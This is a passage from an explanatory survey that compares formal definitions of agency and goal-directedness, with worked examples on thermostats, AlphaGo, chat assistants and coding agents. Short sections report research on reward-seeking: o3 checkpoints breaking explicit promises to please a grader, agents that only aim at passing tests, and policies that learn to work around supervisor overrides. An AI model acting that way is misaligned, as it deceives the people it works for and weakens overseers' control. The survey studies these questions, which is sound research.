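The gain may drift over time but never depends on the input. Apart from the noise, anyone who knows the gain can work back from output to input. In Class II, a fixed operator T replaces the gain:

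R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

T may filter the input or apply a threshold, so the input may no longer be recoverable, and the system may have a memory. The standard example is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before, according to a law that never changes. In Class III the operator itself changes after each output, by some rule G:

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

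Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in that class isn't enough. To show how these systems differ from others, they simulated an ordinary memristor and one that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity, and fed both a signal of rising frequency. They then fitted a straight line to output against input in successive four-second windows. The slope settled to a constant for the ordinary memristor but rose for the adaptive one.

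They put the on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang bang" thermostat in Class II, but in engineering a bang-bang controller is one that switches fully on or off. They based the Class I classification on a simulated thermostat that switches according to an external timing signal, whatever its input, which real thermostats don't do. By their own criteria, a real thermostat belongs in Class II. It outputs "heat on" at both 12° and 16°, so the input can't be recovered from the output. And if it turns on at 17° and off at 22°, its output at 20° depends on whether it was already heating, which is a form of memory. Neither class counts as agency, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion that the thermostat isn't an agent.

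A language model with frozen weights and a growing context is harder to place. If we say that the weights fix a single law and the context is a changing state, the model belongs in Class II with the ordinary memristor. But we could also take the rule to be whatever turns the user's latest message into a reply. If the assistant and the user agree on a private code, the same message then gets a different reply, and the assistant's own earlier replies helped to change the rule. That fits the Class III formula. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks in Class III, which favours the second reading, because such a network can also carry its past in a changing state while its weights stay fixed.

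Under the second reading, the thermostat qualifies again. The device that switches on at 17° and off at 22° follows the rule "stay on below 22°" while it is heating and "stay off above 17°" once it has switched off. Each output selects the next rule, as the formula requires. To exclude the thermostat but include the chat assistant, Kagan and colleagues would have to say how much a rule must change, and their classes don't measure that.

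## Definitions that ask whether a goal predicts the behaviour

Under some definitions, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps predict what the system will do. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett, and researchers have since turned it into two formulas. Definitions based on feedback put a thermostat in the same class as a coding agent because both correct errors, but the two formulas give different results for the thermostat.

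### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways in which someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move.

In the physical stance, we predict what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, we could trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Nobody would do this during a game, but we can predict breakdowns only from this stance, such as the machine doing nothing because it isn't plugged in.

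From the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume each part does its job. Someone who has a computer's program can work out its reply by following the instructions. We also take this stance when we expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin without knowing how the bell works.

To predict a chess computer from the intentional stance, we assume that it will do whatever is most rational, given certain goals and information. We work out what it ought to know about the position, assume that it wants to win, and predict that it will make the best move we can find. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent had to use the intentional stance instead. A person can switch between stances, treating the machine as an opponent during the game and as wiring when it needs repair.

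These predictions are often rough, and they can fail because the person making them is a worse player than the machine. But they rule out most legal moves. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimates that of the very many legal moves in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* makes the same case for language models. According to the post, we could describe them from the physical or design stance, but the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining what they do.

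If a goal is whatever helps an observer predict behaviour, a cleverer observer might not need it. Dennett discusses an objection of this kind from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict every human movement from physics alone. They would no more need goals to predict us than engineers need them to predict a thermostat. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with any of countless finger movements and tones of voice, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description of what the broker wants groups them together. For Dennett, we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. In the same essay, he holds that any system that is reliably predictable in this way really has beliefs, and presents this as a mild form of realism about belief.

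### Any behaviour fits some goal

Dennett himself noticed the main difficulty, which is that this kind of definition could count everything as an intentional system. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that taking the intentional stance towards the lectern gives us no new predictions, since we chose its belief and desire to fit what we already knew it would do.

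Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives the general version. Take any policy at all, and define a utility function over histories h and actions a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 under U at every step and any other policy earns less, so the policy maximizes U. The same argument applies to a robot that only twitches and to a program that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

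Shah was responding to an argument that a very intelligent machine must look as if it maximizes expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it, and that it would therefore be dangerous. The twitching robot also looks like a maximizer, so looking like one isn't enough to make a machine dangerous. Powerful systems may still have goals. Shah expects a system that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. Training that rewards outcomes, as AlphaGo's training rewarded wins, also favours policies whose behaviour can be predicted well from a short statement of a goal.

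A constant reward also fits every policy, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no single experiment can establish that a system's reward isn't constant. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working back from behaviour to the reward behind it.)

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. They list three empty ways to do this for any policy. Applied to AlphaGo's policy network, they come out like this:

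- The network wants nothing in particular, and its planner produces the same moves whatever the reward.
- The network wants to make exactly the moves it makes, and always takes the most rewarding one.
- The network wants to avoid exactly those moves, and always does the opposite of what it wants.

### Two cures

One solution is to penalize complicated goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, argues that we should ask whether it is a good idea to model the system as a maximizer. It isn't for the twitching robot, because we could write a program that generates the twitches directly. A program that treats the same twitches as a goal would also need a routine for maximizing that goal, and would predict no better.

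Preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to identify a system's goal if we have to infer its planner too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Any correct pair of planner and reward yields the policy in one easy step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. We can build all three empty pairs from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are close to this minimum complexity. The interpretation that a sensible person would choose, with its particular mixture of aims and biases, is likely to be longer. Each interpretation also has a counterpart of similar length with the goal reversed. For example, a system that wants to win and plays well can be described about as simply as one that wants to lose but is very bad at losing.

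MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the other solution, which is to exclude goals that refer to the system's own actions. A mouse may have goals about where it ends up or whether it gets the cheese, but not about turning left. This rule excludes Shah's utility function. It also excludes some real goals since, as Shah notes, utility functions over snapshots of the world can't express everything we care about. For instance, someone who wants to win without cheating cares about how they reached the final position.

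### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system: as a "device", by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", by the function it optimizes. Any system fits both descriptions to some degree, so the test is which one gives the observed behaviour a higher probability.

They don't test one device against one agent. They take a weighted average over many devices, called a mixture, and another over many agents. Let M_d be the probability that the device mixture assigns to the observed outputs, given the inputs, and M_g the probability that the agent mixture assigns to them. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

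P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move based on what is in the cell in front of it (six possibilities) and which way it last moved (four). That makes 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and knows the map. It takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The mixture averages over all values of ε, so agents that make mistakes also count.

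Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. A difference of x between the two numbers means odds of eˣ to 1 in favour of the explanation with the lower number.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
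| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changes balloons on the way, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents may not switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the wall-following path much better than a desire to avoid walls does. On the straight path, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. On the detour, the odds rise to nearly 100,000 to 1, although the triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led the triangle to it at all.

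Random movement gets a probability of only 0.08 for "agent", but this doesn't show that the triangle is a device, because the formula compares only those two explanations and both predict random movement poorly. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would produce a score of 138.63 for 100 steps, which is better than either mixture.

The result for the path with a change of balloon depends heavily on the model of an agent. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the odds are about a trillion to one for a device. Orseau and colleagues also tried a model in which an agent may switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. With that model, the odds are about 700 trillion to one for an agent. The switching model seems fairer here because people often change their minds halfway. Still, extreme odds can depend on an unchecked assumption about how agents behave.

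The device mixture matters just as much. These devices react only to the cell ahead and their last move, while the agents know the whole map, so the devices are at a disadvantage on any long route. A device with a table of the right move for every position would go to the balloon just as directly. We would then have to weigh the length of the table against the simplicity of the goal.

Orseau and colleagues consider doing this in general by including every possible program and giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. But some of those "devices" contain a planner and a goal, so they can imitate any agent using a fixed number of extra bits for the planner's code. This limits how high the odds for "agent" can go, however long we watch. If we also penalize devices for slow computation, everything may be classified as an agent, because agents in this framework aren't penalized for the computation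 they use to plan. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of goals to compensate. The definition, which they call "relative" in their subtitle, depends on these choices as well as on the observer's knowledge.

### The thermostat and the Go network

Orseau and colleagues also discuss some of Dennett's examples without calculating anything. They class a falling stone as a device because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. They consider a thermostat borderline because "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the set point" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

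AlphaGo's policy network clearly counts as an agent under this definition. To describe it as a device, we would have to list an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network counts even though it only reacts to the current position and does no search. It also still counts once it is frozen and no longer receives any score for winning, because this definition doesn't depend on where a goal is stored.

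Someone who assumes that the network wants to win can predict a particular move only if they can work out what a good move would be. A beginner can predict the result of the game but hardly any of the moves. The weights predict the probability of every move exactly, but they are a longer description than the goal. The network therefore counts as an agent only if the saving in length outweighs the loss of accuracy, and it isn't obvious that it does over a long enough series of games.

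Orseau and colleagues also leave out the design stance. An engineer might say that training made the network good at producing winning moves, and would predict much the same games without attributing a goal to the network.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues use random guessing as the baseline instead of a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a utility function predicts a system's behaviour than this baseline does.

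To calculate it, we first choose which variables are the system's decisions and what the utility function U depends on. Next, we need to know how something pursuing U would behave. Assuming perfect play would be too strict, since a system can pursue a goal badly. So for every level of expected utility that is attainable, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that attains it. Such a policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it builds in no assumptions beyond that level of success. This gives a range of model policies, from hopeless to perfect. MEG is the score of whichever one best predicts the real policy π:

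MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π* is a model policy, D is a decision, Pa_D is what the system observes before making it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts the choice, and the second measures how well random guessing does. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can smell which side it is on, and goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model policies for a single decision like this go to the cheese with probability

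e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β says how strongly the choice depends on utility. At β = 0 the mouse picks a side at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese ever more reliably. The best match is β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which gives exactly 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is therefore 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that picks sides at random scores 0.

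Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. If β stayed fixed, a mouse that always gets the cheese would seem more goal-directed towards the doubled utilities than towards the original ones, though both express the same preferences.

Reversing the utilities doesn't change the score either. A mouse that always runs from the cheese also gets 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. That would distinguish this mouse from one that always goes to the cheese, but it wouldn't show whether the mouse dislikes cheese or is consistently bad at getting it.

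If we don't know which utility function to test, we can try a class of them and keep the highest score. If only the cheese matters, there are three to try: liking it, disliking it, and not caring.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff that runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up. Goal squares are worth +10, cliff squares −10 and all others −1. They calculated one score against this reward and another against the utility function over squares that best predicted the system's behaviour, which they searched for with a small neural network.

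One experiment varied how often the policy acted at random. With 10% random actions, the policy scored 2.4 nats against the reward and 26.1 nats against the best-fitting utility function. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9 nats, and with 90% both were close to zero. So both measures fall as behaviour becomes more random, as they should.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprisingly large for a policy built to pursue the reward nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that the model policies make a mistake less often when it would lose more reward, whereas this policy acted at random regardless of how much reward it might lose. Even occasional random steps near a cliff are a poor match for the behaviour of a model policy pursuing a reward that penalises falling. The score again depends on a model of how agents make mistakes.

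In the other experiment, the policy was always optimal, and the goal became easier because it covered more squares. Measured against the true reward, the scores were 37.8 nats for a goal of length one, 21.4 for two, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. The score fell as the goal became easier, except for a small rise at length four. When many policies do well on a goal, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it.

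The score against the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32.1 and 35.4 for all lengths of the goal region. Even with the longest region, the optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour better. A system can therefore look most strongly directed at a goal that its designers never specified. The best-fitting score is supposed to be the maximum, but for the shortest region it was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 against the true reward. The search doesn't always find the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on the maximum.

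### Why different tasks can't share one cut-off

The highest possible MEG is the sum of log |dom(D)| over all decisions, so it grows with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. A decision with two options adds at most 0.69 nats, while the opening move in Go, which has 361 options, adds at most 5.89 nats.

A mouse that makes fifty separate choices and goes to the cheese only 60% of the time scores about 0.02 nats per choice, or 1.0 in total. A mouse that makes one choice and always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. If we counted every score above 0.8 as goal-directed, only the first mouse would qualify, even though the second is more reliable.

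MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and fifty choices can provide more evidence than one, so this isn't a mistake in the measure. But someone who wants to know how goal-directed a system is, rather than how sure we can be, needs another number. An obvious step is to divide MEG by its maximum, which gives the perfect mouse 1, the mouse from the original example 0.28 and the mediocre one 0.03. The score still depends on how finely we divide up the options.

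### Choosing what to score against

If we score a language model against the text it writes, Shah's problem applies again, because the model's actions are its tokens and the text is just a record of them. For a model that picks tokens without any randomness, some utility function gives a high value to exactly the text it produces and a low value to everything else. A model that writes 1,000 tokens, choosing each from 100,000 options, can therefore get the maximum score of about 11,500 nats, whether it repeats one word or writes a persuasive letter.

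To learn anything, we have to score the model against something beyond its text, such as whether the reader signs a contract. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero if the text does not influence that outcome.

We can also miss the variable that matters. The paper gives the example of a content recommender that we suspect of influencing its users' preferences. If we measure only clicks, the recommender may score low even if it is very effective at changing users' opinions. A low score means only that the variables we chose contain little evidence of a goal.

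A driverless car goes wherever its passenger asks, so no single destination predicts its route from day to day. The goal "reach the destination that the passenger named" predicts it well, but we can test that goal only if the utility function includes the passenger's instruction as a variable. The same is true of other systems that follow instructions, such as a coding agent responding to a user's request.

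We don't have to wait for distant results to test whether a system is goal-directed. If its decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it must look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that any system directed at an outcome next week is also directed at some outcome tomorrow.

A harder problem is that MEG scores behaviour only in the situations the system meets. Two copies of a car's software might differ only in which way they turn out of the garage. One then spends the day on familiar roads, and the other among roadworks that it handles badly. Their policies are almost the same, but their scores could be very different. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and observing how the system responds might separate true goals from spurious ones, as in Kenton and colleagues'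 causal test.

To do the calculation, we must be able to run different policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough. The calculation may also be intractable for large problems. CliffWorld has forty squares, but nobody could list all the situations a coding agent might meet.

### Whether the score measures anything objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that these difficulties can't be fixed and that goal-directedness has no objective measure. They work through variations on the mouse example.

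Suppose a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering about. In another maze, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whatever it does. MEG is zero for every policy in both mazes because no choice affects utility. Rajcic and Søgaard object that a score of zero for every mouse makes them all equally goal-directed and doesn't show that any particular mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but this only means that these mazes provide no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so we should test it in a maze that contains some.

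Their point about granularity is more serious. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or relief from hunger. All these goals predict the same path through a maze with one piece of cheese in it, so they get the same score. We can build a maze in which two of them predict different paths, but we can always think of another pair that it doesn't separate. This problem also arises in practice. In CliffWorld, the utility function that best predicted the policy was narrower than the reward the policy was optimal for. A company that wants to know whether its coding agent aims at working software or only at passing tests needs to distinguish between such goals.

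The paper also adds a second mouse to the example. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and each has to consider what the other expects, the causal model contains a loop and the usual calculation no longer works. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for groups of language-model agents. Treating the group as one system avoids the loop but gives no information about the goals of its members.

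Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett could accept most of that, since the fit is still an objective fact. Their argument rules out a score for "the goal-directedness of Codex" that doesn't specify the formal model, the goal and the environment.

### Ability and willingness

A low MEG score can mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it is bad at reaching it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) separates the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. If the task is to build the tallest possible tower from blocks, a model that is poor at measuring blocks can therefore score 1 with a shorter tower, provided it fully uses the capabilities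 it has.

Good performance can also mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may still be helpful when that serves its objective. A test of behaviour alone would then give that system a high score, so the paper also examines what the model represents internally.

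### The seven systems

The verdicts on the thermostat and the Go network in the device column below are informal ones from Orseau and colleagues. All other verdicts are estimates of what each test would show.

| System | Goal to test | Does the goal beat a device description? | Does the goal beat chance (MEG)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room near 20° | Borderline | Yes, by the maximum |
| AlphaGo's policy network | Winning the game | Yes | Yes |
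| Driverless car | Reaching the named destination safely | Yes | Yes, if the score includes the destination |
| Plain language model | None that holds across texts | No | Not for anything its text can't affect |
| Chat assistant | Giving the user a helpful answer | Probably | Probably, if the score includes the request and the effect on the user |
| Coding agent | Making the requested change work | Yes | Yes, if the score includes the request |
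| Group of agents | Carrying out the shared plan | Yes, if there is a shared plan | Yes, taken as one unit |

The two tests give different results for the thermostat because they compare the goal with different things. At each reading, the thermostat takes the option that brings the room closer to 20°, so it scores the full 0.69 nats per decision under MEG, like the perfect mouse. A one-line rule would predict the thermostat equally well, but that doesn't affect its MEG score. Someone who thinks a thermostat obviously has no goals should prefer the test that compares the goal with devices. MEG is better suited to deciding whether an outcome that a system keeps producing is an accident.

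A base language model fails this test because no single goal predicts its output for both a sermon and a shopping list. A character's desire for revenge may help us predict the next page of one story, but it stops helping when someone gives the model a different story. A chat assistant is trained to play one character in nearly every conversation, so the same few goals keep predicting its replies.

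## Definitions that ask whether the system would adapt if its actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm counts as an agent because it would set another price if it learned that its customers reacted differently to prices. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe to separate agents from things whose behaviour suits an outcome by accident. The rock is not an agent, even though "it wants to stop the water" is a short and accurate description of what it does, because in a wider pipe it would let water past and nothing about it would change to prevent that.

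### The mouse on the ice

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so it moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways: it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. So

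P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds in the remaining 0.30 of cases. Changing p or q can change which choice is better:

| Moves as intended (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Right succeeds | Left succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

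An informed mouse switches to going left if the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice usually sends it the wrong way. If both are true, it should go right again. In the last row, the cheese has become much less likely to be on the right, but going right is still better, so a perfectly rational mouse keeps going right. A failure to adapt therefore counts against a system only if the change made another policy better.

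### Rules and single trials

The test distinguishes two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe a single trial: which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it got the cheese. Mechanism variables describe the rules behind those events: the mouse's decision rule, the probability of slipping and the probability that the cheese is on the right.

Suppose the mouse has learned over many trials to go right, and we move the cheese to the left once, without warning. The mouse goes right and probably misses the cheese. We can't infer anything about its goals from this, because it had already settled on a policy and couldn't know about the change. Kenton and colleagues call this kind of change a post-policy intervention. The test for agency uses pre-policy interventions, in which we change where the cheese usually is, give the mouse enough trials to find out, and then see which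 way it goes.

Their algorithm finds decisions and goals without assuming in advance who the agent is:

1. Hold all variables fixed except two, vary one of the two, and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow between them. For the mouse, arrows run from the slipping probability and the cheese probability to the decision rule.
2. Cut the links that make a variable useful for something else. If the cheese appears or not regardless of where the mouse stands, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. The arrow from the cheese probability survives this step, because nothing in the model comes after the cheese.
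3. Cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position, so that it slides about at random whatever it chooses. If the decision rule still changed when the cheese moved, the mouse couldn't be changing it to get the cheese, and the algorithm would discard the arrow.
4. The arrows that remain are "terminal". A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and a variable whose mechanism sends one is a goal.

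Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose a policy with the highest expected utility, but few real mice meet this condition. Another is that no two agents share a goal. This assumption fails when a robot helps a person whose preferences it can only infer from the person's behavior. Both pursue the same goal, and the algorithm merges them into one agent. It would presumably do the same to a group of language-model agents working on a shared task.

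### What passes

Humans pass this test easily because we can tell a person that an action now has a different effect. A finished thermostat fails because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because designers who knew about the rewiring would probably have built it differently.

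In reinforcement learning (RL), a program adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The program would arrive at a different policy if actions had different effects, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent. The finished policy generally doesn't count as one, because it no longer changes.

A training process can adapt to some changes and ignore others. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies cases in which something, such as a human supervisor, overrides the action a policy chose. Policies that maximize reward take the overrides into account, but Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, ignores them. If the experimenter instead builds the same interference into the environment, Q-learning learns to allow for it. Designers might prefer a system that ignores overrides, because it won't learn to work around its supervisor.

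### Why the two tests disagree about AlphaGo

AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent under Orseau and colleagues' prediction test, but not under Kenton and colleagues' rule for frozen policies.

If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep choosing the moves that used to win, and it would lose. The process that trained it would have produced a different network under the new rules. The trained network responds to its opponent by applying one fixed rule to different positions. Its input can't include the rule change, because it describes only the game on the board.

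The prediction test doesn't cover this case because it scores a system only on the games it actually plays. In those games, a network that could never change its strategy might make exactly the same moves as a player who would change strategy under new rules. The adaptation test depends on how a system would play in games that nobody has played, so even a complete record of ordinary games can't show whether the system passes.

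Kenton and colleagues consider this a flaw in the prediction test, which they say could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that the test can't work when a system has very few options. "Go right" is already about as short as any goal that might explain the mouse's behavior, so describing the mouse by a goal doesn't shorten the description.

The Go network isn't much like the rock, though, because training adjusted its weights towards winning, whereas the rock's shape has nothing to do with the pipe. Someone about to play against the network should assume that it wants to win, but someone thinking of using it under different rules should assume that it doesn't.

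### Frozen weights and a changed tool

A coding agent's weights are normally frozen while it works, so it may fail for the same reason. However, if its instructions warn that the command for running the tests now deletes them, it will probably stop using that command. Whether the agent meets the definition depends on whether this counts as a change in its policy.

If the coding agent's policy is the function from everything in the prompt to the next token, a warning that its actions will have different effects doesn't change that policy. The warning is just another input, like a new position on a Go board. But by that reasoning people might not count as agents either, since a warning is also an input to a person. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually act differently once informed, and they mention natural language as an easy way to inform them. It seems fairer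 to treat the coding agent the same way and define its policy as the rule it follows for the rest of the task, which the warning does change. The Go network still doesn't count, because it has no input through which it could learn of the new rules.

This reading includes some simple devices. Many thermostats have a switch for heating or cooling. If someone rewires the heater and also flips the switch, the thermostat adapts to the one change its designers provided for. A coding agent can adapt to many changes that nobody planned for, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show this difference.

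In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) came close to running the test on language-model agents. They gave each agent 28 tools with meaningless names, so it had to find out what a tool did by trying it. Between tasks, they reassigned the names of seven tools without telling the agent, so the same command had a new effect. Each model attempted 20 episodes of five tasks.

| Model | Episodes completed, names fixed | Episodes completed, names reassigned | Actions per completed episode |
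|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 116, rising to 194 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90% | 81, rising to 152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 35% | 107, rising to 159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 0% | 86, then none completed |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly adapted. We can conclude little from GPT-5.4's zero, because it rarely finished an episode even when nothing changed. The successful models adapted slowly, and Sonnet 5 tried an outdated name 2.33 times per task. The names had moved in a cycle, so an agent that had already identified every tool could have found a missing one with six extra calls, but the agents mostly searched through the tools instead. This doesn't affect whether they meet the definition, which doesn't require a system to adapt efficiently.

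How easily a model adapts when its tools change depends on what it is told about them and how it was trained. *Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration* (2025) reports an experiment in which the set of available tools changed partway through. A model with the tools' names and descriptions adapted quickly, one with only names took longer, and one with bare identifiers never adapted properly. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model trained to imitate examples tended to keep calling a tool that had been replaced, while a model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes switched to the new one.

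An agent can also switch tools for no good reason. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites work in which small edits to tool descriptions sharply changed which tools models preferred. So if we rewrite a tool's description and the agent picks another tool, it may be reacting to the wording and not to the effect. To check, we need a comparison in which only the wording changes. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) sets up such a test by renaming tools without changing their functions, and any agent that uses an old name gets an error.

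### Finding a goal by changing a belief

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a related causal definition to infer the intentions of RL agents and language models from their behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about the consequences of its actions to find out whether models aim at what their developers intend or at whatever the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) rewards. The two aims usually lead to the same behaviour.

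Researchers took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of an RL run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

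The late checkpoint's choice therefore depends heavily on what it believes the grader rewards. This doesn't show that it values the grader's approval for its own sake. It might want approval to avoid modification, for example, and Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish these motives. Step 2 of Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would in principle do so. We would have to convince the model that approval has no further consequences and see whether it still pursued approval.

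Højmark and colleagues didn't simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test. Similarly, a coding agent that is told a tool has changed may carry on as before just because it doesn't believe the message. Training on documents avoids this problem but changes the weights, so the experiment compares two modified copies and doesn't directly test one frozen system.

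### The seven systems

Kenton and colleagues judge the thermostat directly, and their general rule for frozen policies covers the Go network. The other verdicts are estimates.

| System | A change to try | Does it adapt by itself? | Does it adapt together with its designers or training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | No | Yes |
| AlphaGo's policy network | The player with less territory wins | No | Yes |
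| Driverless car | The brakes lose half their force | Yes, if it measures how quickly it slows down | Yes |
| Plain language model | Readers react differently to its text | No | No, because its training scores only prediction |
| Chat assistant | The user can no longer open links | Yes, if the user says so | Yes |
| Coding agent | A command has a new effect | Usually, once it has the information | Yes |
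| Group of agents | One member's reports become unreliable | Probably, if another member checks them | Yes |

### Functional agency

Miehling and colleagues base functional agency on Kenton and colleagues' idea, but they also require a system to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. A system that adapted by trial and error without representing outcomes might meet Kenton and colleagues' definition but not this stricter one.

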